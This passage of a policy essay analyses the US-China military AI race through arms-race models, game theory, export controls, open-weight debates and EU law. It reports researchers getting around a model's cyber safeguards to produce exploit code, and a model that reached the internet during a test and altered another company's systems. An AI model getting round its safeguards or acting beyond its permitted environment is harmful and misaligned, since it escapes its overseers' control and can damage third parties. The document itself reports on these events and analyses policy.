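The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure the restraining effect of cost, which grows with a state's own arms. The terms g and h stand for everything that would make a state arm even if its rival had no weapons, such as an old grievance or a domestic lobby.

The two states settle at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. Suppose a = b = 1, g = h = 10, and both states react equally strongly, so k = l. At the stable level, x equals y and neither changes, so kx − x + 10 = 0, which gives x = 10/(1 − k).

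- If k = l = 0.5, both sides settle at 20.
- If k = l = 0.8, they settle at 50.
- If k = l = 1.2, they never settle, because each increase provokes a larger one.

The grievances and the cost of arms are the same in these cases. Raising g would raise the level of arms at which the states settle, but it could not start an endless build-up. American spending prompted by the war in Ukraine or low munitions stocks belongs in g, while spending prompted by Chinese purchases belongs in k.

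A belief that the rival is racing could raise k in two ways. Officials who hold it may read an ordinary purchase, such as a PLA request for a translation tool, as part of a plan to win, and respond more strongly. They may also overestimate what the rival has. Suppose a government reacts with a strength of 0.8 to the arms it thinks its rival owns, but overestimates those arms by 50%. The strength of its reaction to the rival's real arms is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If both governments make that mistake, the contest never settles, whereas with accurate estimates it would have settled at 50.

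Scharre similarly warns that the greater danger is that "the perception of a race" will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, according to a summary by CNAS (2019), the Washington think tank where he works. He therefore advises governments not to claim that there is an AI arms race.

These numbers are only illustrative. Calculating k for American and Chinese military AI would require comparable spending figures for both countries over many years. The states in Richardson's model also react mechanically, while real governments can negotiate, run out of money or change policy after an election.

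### The missile gap

The United States made a mistake of this kind between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype ICBMs in service by mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought it could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

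Satellite photographs then showed that there was no such force. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the real number of operational Soviet ICBMs at about four.

Meanwhile, the United States had hurried its first ICBMs into service and stationed shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but Kennedy still sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes that spring. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force later in the decade. In 1972, when the two countries agreed to freeze their ICBM launchers, the Soviet Union had about 1,600, including those under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

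In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and a co-author draw on nuclear history to warn of "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that does not suit a state's security situation. The missile gap is a good example, although fear of the gap was only one reason for the American programmes. Generals, manufacturers and members of Congress had their own reasons to want missiles.

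The case does not show that alarm about a rival is always exaggerated. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, and it was reasonable for the 1958 intelligence estimate to describe what the country could build. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found that later American forecasts repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy during the 1960s.

A false "AI gap" would be harder to correct than a false missile gap, because satellite photographs can show launch pads but not a fine-tuned model on an isolated network or a target detector inside a drone. The public evidence on the PLA consists largely of tenders, papers and suppliers' boasts, and an analyst who believed all of it could easily overestimate what Chinese units have in service.

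### Three games

Even if two countries are racing, they may be making a mistake. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would be in their interest. Her example is a group of chess champions playing chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

Game theorists describe incentives with payoff tables. In the table below, countries A and B each choose to develop AI either slowly and carefully or fast. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for A. The games are symmetrical, so B's payoffs follow the same pattern.

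| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Grace's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A fast, B slow | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A slow, B fast | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both fast | 2 | 2 | −2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by going fast whatever B does, getting 4 rather than 3 if B is slow and 2 rather than 1 if B is fast. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both went slowly. This is the usual argument for racing. Grace disputes it in an article for Time, after summarizing it as the claim that if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, for example in China, may determine the future. To avoid racing, the countries would need an agreement with a penalty for cheating larger than the one point it gains. Trust would not be enough, because A would go fast even if it were certain that B would not.

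The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Here A prefers to go slowly if B does too, and goes fast only out of fear that B will. If p is the probability that B goes slowly, A's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from going slowly and 3p + 2(1 − p) from going fast, so going slowly is better when p is above one half. Inspections or a credible public commitment could therefore persuade A to go slowly without any punishment, while a speech that convinced A that B was racing could lead A to go fast.

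Grace's case is different because going fast is bad even for the country that does it. She compares advanced AI to the Trojan horse. Several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates because each fears that its enemies will get the treasure first, but nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city therefore has no reason to bring in the largest horse just because other cities are hurrying.

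Grace's column takes the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and subtracts two points from both countries for each country that goes fast, because of the added risk of a disaster. A now does better by going slowly whatever B does, scoring 3 instead of 2 if B goes slowly and −1 instead of −2 if B goes fast. Going slowly becomes the better choice once each fast developer lowers both countries' scores by more than one point, because a country gains only one point by going fast before the deduction.

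People who disagree about racing often disagree about the size of this shared risk. Someone who thinks advanced AI is about as dangerous as a new aircraft will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks it might escape human control will see the case Grace describes. Grace does not claim to know which view is right. She argues only that the incentives do "not clearly" create a race, and that people who ask others to bear the dangers of a race should first show that one exists.

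Her argument applies best to the most powerful general models. A small detector that recognises trucks will not escape anyone's control, and a country may gain from having it before its rival does. The most obvious danger to its owner is that it might fail in use.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety slows a team down. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

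Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by D. The other team can overtake the leader only by reducing its own safety to just below s − D. It will do so if that gives it more than letting the leader win:

s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. If the rival's skill stays the same but enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, it can choose complete safety.

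Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. In one case, two teams have full enmity and skills drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any skill level, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If both teams know both skill levels, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average risk is about 67%. Teams cut safety the most when they know they are close competitors. Governments that want to reduce the danger might therefore do better to share testing methods than to reveal how capable their systems are.

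The model makes two strong assumptions, that the first team to finish takes everything and that safety only slows a team down. The second is doubtful for weapons. An army gains little from a drone that crashes or attacks its own trucks, so testing is part of making it useful. Scharre nevertheless gives an example of a military programme skipping tests. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager blamed the incomplete testing on a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Competition with China would add to the pressure that military programmes already face.

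### Whether a race justifies lighter regulation

Companies and politicians who invoke China usually want fewer rules at home. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Google told the US government that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of the global competition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

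Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He does not dispute that AI development raises security problems, but he asks whether removing safety rules would solve them and identifies three assumptions behind the claim that it would.

Abiri rejects the assumption that a technological lead lasts. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that a country that gives up safety rules for speed therefore gains only a brief advantage. Distillation and open weights support his argument, because both pass one developer's progress on to others. But benchmark gaps don't measure differences in military capability, and past leads may be a poor guide to future ones if leading models can greatly speed up the research that produces their successors.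 A country that was a few months ahead at that point might keep pulling away.

Abiri also disputes that rules necessarily slow innovation. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty about liability, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This is his least convincing argument, because emissions standards created demand for a new product, whereas a requirement to test a model before release mainly adds work. A better argument is that some checks take little time, such as the assessment of up to 30 days in Trump's June 2026 order.

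Finally, Abiri denies that deregulation makes a country safer overall. A model released without adequate checks may help a foreign propagandist or someone trying to make a biological weapon, and in the longer run a rushed system might escape its developer's control. If several countries remove their safeguards at the same time, each becomes more exposed to the others' mistakes as well as its own. The paper's title refers to this shared risk.

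The opposing view is most convincing where a rule would bind only one side. If Ukraine alone had refused to put guidance software on its drones, it would have lost more of them to jamming, and Russia would have had no reason to do the same. The argument is much less convincing for civilian rules. Repealing the European Union's AI Act, which exempts purely military systems, would not speed up weapons development, except perhaps indirectly through the companies that supply armies. Dropping a rule that requires an army to test its own weapons may give its rival an advantage. A race is a reason to consider the harm from delay when judging a particular rule, but not to assume that the harm is large.

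### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Those who argue for racing also assume that the rival will not slow down or accept limits, so there is no point in asking. The United States and China did negotiate in 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

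Even the name was not quite settled. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Before the next meeting, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention this. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel, what counted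 as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Without such details, one side could mistake the other's software failure for an attack, which the channel is meant to prevent.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

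The new commitment would be easy to keep. If a general orders the launch of a thousand drones, a human has been involved in launching the operation, even if the drones then choose every target themselves. The word "major" also allows smaller attacks with no human involvement. Neither government has to give up a weapon or allow inspections, so the agreement is weak evidence that either would accept a more demanding limit.

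It is better evidence against the idea that China will not negotiate. Both governments evidently see a shared danger in accidents and misunderstandings, as players in a stag hunt would, and they were willing to say so while competing hard elsewhere. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Cold War had a similar mixture of cooperation and rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and both built hundreds more in between.

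## American export controls on AI models and chips

While Trump and Xi were negotiating over AI in 2026, the US government was limiting foreigners' access to American AI technology, mainly through export controls. Officials have tried to apply these controls to the chips used to train and run models, to the weights of finished models and, for 18 days in June 2026, to the use of two models on an American company's servers.

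### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles export licences for most American dual-use technology. It can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a control list that gives each type of item a classification number, which determines the countries to which its export requires a licence. Other rules depend on the buyer or the purpose, and the controls on chip exports to China include both kinds, as Steinfeld (2025) explains. A fairly ordinary computer might go to a hospital in Shanghai without a licence but need one if the seller knows that a People's Liberation Army unit will use it.

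BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular product. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS has sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shares a controlled chip design with a colleague on a work visa may need a licence.

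### Why published weights need no licence

The regulations exempt technology and software that the public can already obtain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exemption also has a practical reason, since BIS judges an application partly by who will receive the item, and a file on a public website has no particular recipient.

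Meta therefore needed no licence when researchers at AVIC, the Chinese state defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 to simulate radar jamming. The US government could have acted only before Meta published the weights, and it had no rule for doing so. The United States had a similar argument over encryption software in the 1990s. Khlaaf and colleagues recall that the government controlled strong encryption tightly at first and eventually relaxed the rules.

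### The January 2025 rule on weights

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091, which covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 executive order. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) describe three tiers of countries: trusted allies had easier access to chips and weights, countries of concern were refused access, and the rest had quotas based on computing power.

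Under the rule, a company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations might have needed a licence to copy the weights to a data centre abroad. Foreign customers could still have used the model over the internet, because the weights would have stayed in the United States. If the company had published the weights, the rule would not have applied to them.

At the time, the exemption for open weights made little difference. Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per weight per token, its training took 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. The adaptation of existing models was a bigger gap in the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* estimates that fine-tuning a model for a specialised use, including a military one, can cost as little as $200.

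On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. It said the rule "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with other countries, but neither reason concerned what foreign armies might gain from the weights.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

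At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The company needed a licence to let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model in the United States or abroad. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the requirement took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone.

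The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping the product available over safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known.

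Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to Kimi could check the result. If the result is correct, the directive kept foreigners from using an American model for something a Chinese model could already do.

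The government relaxed the export controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable new models, along with computing power to test them. Trump's order of 2 June had only asked companies for such access, and HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the arrangement can be after the directive.

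Other companies used the shutdown in their marketing. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to use open weights, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the shutdown on the lack of a standard process for evaluating such risks and of proportionate remedies. For example, a requirement to fix the bypass within a few days would have left hundreds of millions of users with a working model.

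### Whether hosted access is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on any access to it. Controls on weights fit the law best because the weights are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who are needed to fix a security problem.

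Some outputs might also count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool. But the letter named the two models and did not specify any kind of output.

The government would therefore have had to show that access itself is an export, and Harvard Law Review doubts that it could. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees its weights or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover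 it.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to copy its abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version. The distillation argument also gives the letter weak support, because it might justify restricting an account that sends millions of questions but not cutting off someone who sends ten.

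The letter's stated basis was also odd, because it cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner, including Canadian civilians. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court much less reason to rule on the case.

Even a lawful nationality rule would be a poor way to keep foreign armies from using AI models, because it would mainly affect foreigners who tell the truth about themselves. Anthropic did not offer commercial access in China, but the people it accused of copying Claude for Alibaba had allegedly used fraudulent accounts. Better checks on identity, payment and unusual patterns of use would be more likely to catch a military user.

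### The argument over open weights

A month after the Fable dispute, the government turned to open models. It had accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released. According to a second Lawfare article, officials considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. They also considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

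Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter against broad restrictions on open models. They had commercial reasons to sign, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models and Microsoft rents out servers. But they also conceded in the letter, reproduced in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer cannot control the weights after release.

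Competition is one of the letter's main arguments. A business that can run a model itself depends less on a single supplier, which might raise prices or withdraw a product. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that anyone can build specialised tools on an open model, while a closed model's provider will build only a few. The same reasoning applies to defence supply. CSIS found preliminary reasons to think that the Pentagon would benefit from a varied supply of open models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how awkward it can be to depend on one company's model.

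Openness also helps security researchers, who can inspect the weights and test a model without the developer's permission. When commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in to its own systems, for example, the company finished the work with a Chinese open model.

Where military use is concerned, the most important argument for letting American companies publish model weights is that foreign models would remain available anyway. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In July 2026 Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity". If American companies stopped publishing weights, the PLA could go on using DeepSeek and Qwen, which it already requests by name. This argument is convincing for American models that are about as good as the Chinese ones or worse. It would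 not justify publishing an American model far ahead of them, because the PLA would gain something it could not get at home.

China may also restrict access to its open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes draft export controls from Beijing as a sign that its policy may be changing. Such controls would make Chinese models harder for other countries to get, but the PLA could presumably still use them.

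*Where the Weight Lies*, by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026), examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on where a government intervenes. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The main candidates are the release of a model, the companies that host it, the chips it runs on and sales to known military buyers.

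### Control before release

A government can block all access to a model's weights only before the developer publishes them. According to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the Trump administration now reviews some advanced models before release but apparently leaves out open-weight ones. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government had still not published its framework by October, so it was unclear which models the review covered.

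MacCarthy thinks banning open models is a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and it would be strange to exempt that version from the tests version 1.1 needed just because its weights are open.

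Opponents say that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. That is true, but the developer of a closed model has a chance to detect this. A better answer is to test open models with their safeguards removed. If a model can then break into well-protected networks by itself, the government knows that any army could use it to do so after publication.

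Review before release would delay developers, and it raises a constitutional problem. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. American courts have required film licensing systems to provide quick decisions and prompt judicial review, so that officials cannot suppress a film simply by delaying it.

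A less drastic proposal, on the legal website Just Security, would restrict only the riskiest models, such as those that could help design biological weapons, to vetted researchers. Meta tried something similar with the first Llama, but copies soon spread beyond the approved researchers. A safety review would also miss most of the publicly known military uses. Models that translate, summarize documents or detect trucks would pass any reasonable safety test, because civilians need the same skills.

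### Control at the host

Most people download model weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to American law, so MacCarthy proposes using them to enforce a ban on models that fail safety tests. He compares the objection that only outlaws would then have such models to the familiar argument against gun control.

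The comparison with guns is only partly right, because someone has to manufacture every gun, whereas a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and can be copied onto a portable drive. Still, a hosting ban would probably keep a dangerous model from many ordinary criminals, who may lack the skill or hardware to run it themselves.

It would do little against a foreign army, which can get a copy of a model from a host in another country and run it on its own network. MacCarthy proposes dealing with foreign hosts by cooperating with China on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That might work against criminals, but China has no reason to help the United States keep Chinese models from the PLA.

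A broad ban on hosting Chinese models would do more harm. American start-ups use them widely, and Brookings expects bans to invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate. As a comparison, it says that high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars have raised prices.

### Chips and current licensing for China

Export controls suit chips better than model weights because chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and an army cannot copy them. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China according to a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second measure matters because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together.

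The Trump administration loosened this policy in December 2025, when it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and took a 25% share of the revenue. The approval process lets officials refuse a military buyer, but the payment does not check what customers do with the chips. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again in November 2026.

Gupta and Reddie blame such reversals on the lack of a clear definition of the harm the controls should prevent. They argue that without one, the debate became a negotiation over industrial interests. The stated reasons for withdrawing the 2025 rule were indeed largely commercial and diplomatic. But a definition would not have removed those interests, and an administration that wanted to sell chips could have argued that the sales were safe.

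The evidence on whether chip controls work is mixed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, so the controls did not keep China from building a leading open model. The Lawfare article on the Fable shutdown also argues that they failed to preserve the American lead. But the narrow gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unrestricted access to chips. A more moderate article in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

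The controls cost American companies sales. Steinfeld warns that the controls also encourage China to invest in its own chip industry, including in directions the United States cannot control. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling and inconsistent enforcement among allies as further problems.

Small military purchases are still hard to stop, and a drone needs only a small computing module like those sold for civilian robots. A March 2026 commentary in The Washington Times recommends focusing the controls on very large computing clusters and sensitive military uses. Limits on clusters could weaken the general models that the PLA later adopts, but they would not affect the detectors on its drones.

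### Known military buyers

Export rules can also target the customer when a foreign army buys directly from an American company or pays it to fine-tune a model. These rules place little burden on most sellers, who have no foreign military customers, and they can stop maintenance and training as well as the first sale.

These export controls depend on what the seller knows. In theory, existing rules require a licence for software meant for model training if the exporter knows of a military use. The National Security Policy Center's *Beyond Export Controls* says such knowledge is nearly impossible to prove from code or changes to weights. A chip dealer can at least ask for a delivery address, but a buyer can use an intermediary, as Northwestern Polytechnical University did for two H200 chips.

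If the United States put a model developer such as Moonshot on the Entity List, American companies would need a licence to send it controlled technology, including chips. Moonshot could still publish its weights, and the PLA could still use them. The listing might weaken Moonshot's future models, so it is best understood as another kind of chip control.

### Surveillance and targeting

Thresholds and safety reviews are mostly meant to prevent a few kinds of disaster, such as an attack with biological weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this focus leaves out the military work AI already does in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). For example, the 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, but had no equivalent for models trained on faces, phone records or aerial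 photographs.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the problem lies in training data, because AI systems use much the same chips and software but differ in what they have learned. Commercial models learn from web pages and purchased records that contain details of people's lives. Researchers have shown that users can sometimes extract these details by questioning a model, and a foreign army could do the same. A 2024 executive order restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to certain countries, but it does not cover models trained on that data.

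They recommend treating personal information in training data as a security risk and extending the limits on data transfers to cover the models themselves. They also want developers of military AI to be able to trace where the data and human labour behind a system came from. They say governments should study whether separate military models would be safer, and should limit the personal data that intelligence agencies can obtain from private companies.

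### Would removing personal data help?

Removing personal data would have made little difference in most of the known cases. ChatBIT answered questions about military subjects, PLA Unit 96941 summarised computer code, and Ukrainian drones recognise vehicles, none of which requires information about private citizens.

Even in surveillance, a model usually receives personal information when someone uses it rather than during training. Suppose an intelligence officer has a month of location records for 10,000 phones and wants to know which owners sleep near an air base. The officer can give the records to a model trained without any private addresses, or run an ordinary database search. Khlaaf and colleagues describe a similar case, in which people used face recognition to find web pages about a stranger and then used a language model to work out the person's name and job. Because the face search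 supplied the pages, removing personal information from the language model's training data might not have prevented the identification.

The proposal would still reduce the risk that a model reveals an address or medical detail that it memorised. Developers could filter out many phone numbers and identity numbers at a reasonable cost. Removing all personal information would be far harder, because a useful model must be able to identify France's leader or a particular book's author. Removing it after training is also unreliable. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered data that a developer had tried to remove from a model.

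Limits on the sale of personal data are more promising, because they would deprive both the developer and the intelligence officer of the records. They would also address Amodei's worry about government profiles compiled from commercial data. They would not affect records that an army intercepts itself.

Militaries benefit from being able to trace the training data behind the systems they buy. If a drone's detector misidentified ambulances, investigators would want to know which images it had learned from and who had labelled them. An army could require such records in a contract, though many commercial developers would struggle to comply because their data comes from so many sources. Separate military models would make tracing easier, but training a good one from scratch is expensive. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that such models would still make mistakes and that attackers could extract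 data from them.

### Testing for military skills

Gupta and Reddie share the objection to compute thresholds but would regulate systems by what they can do. One of their examples is Zhousidun, a Chinese data set for training models to find radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such a model needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that the thresholds cover, but its only obvious use is military.

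They define AI weaponization as the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or the system's immediate capability to do either. The harm can be physical, digital or psychological, and the definition also covers systems that materially help someone else to cause it. They would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to recognise military targets, but include one that needs only a cheap modification.

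The boundary between minor modification and substantial retraining is hard to apply to fine-tuning, the most common case. Fine-tuning an open detector to recognise tanks takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to train it, so it seems like a minor modification. If the regulator treated it as one, the definition could cover almost every general object detector, including those in wildlife cameras. If the regulator counted it as substantial retraining, the definition would leave out the models that armies adapt.

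Gupta and Reddie propose a standing set of tests to decide which systems are dangerous. A targeting test might measure how many vehicles a model finds in aerial images, and how many of its detections are wrong, when the camera is damaged or the enemy is jamming the system. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would design the tests and run them on isolated government computers. Chip makers seeking export licences would have to provide hardware for testing, and the results would determine which chips, models or data need a licence.

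Such tests would give officials better evidence than an operation count. Gupta and Reddie admit that developers could tune their systems to the tests and that a central laboratory could become a bottleneck. A more basic difficulty is that, under their proposal, if a dangerous task can run on mid-range chips, Commerce must update its thresholds to cover them. For finding trucks from a drone, that could mean requiring export licenses for the cheap computers in hobby robots and security cameras. A sensible regulator would probably decline and instead restrict military training data such as Zhousidun, if it had not already been published.

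## European law and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, limits what companies may sell and how organisations may use AI within the Union, whereas American export controls limit who may receive AI technology. The Act excludes military AI, which European lawmakers left to international law. Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to allow two more years for writing them.

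### The AI Act's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. An army that adapts a civilian system for military use is also exempt.

Recital 24, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, gives the reasons for excluding military, defence and national security uses from the Act. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, and defence policy has its own chapter with separate procedures. The recital also calls international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

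The treaty argument is strong, because the Union has little power to legislate on how its members fight. The argument from international law is less complete. The law of war limits attacks, but it has no equivalent of the Act's detailed rules on training data, record-keeping and accuracy. It is also little help with national security in peacetime. If a domestic intelligence service uses a model to sift citizens' messages, the law of war doesn't apply because there is no armed conflict, so the main protections are human rights law and the country's own constitution.

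The word "exclusively" matters to companies because a firm that sells the same camera system to an army and to the border police must comply with the Act. The army can still use the system for military purposes without following the Act.

### Lighter duties for open models

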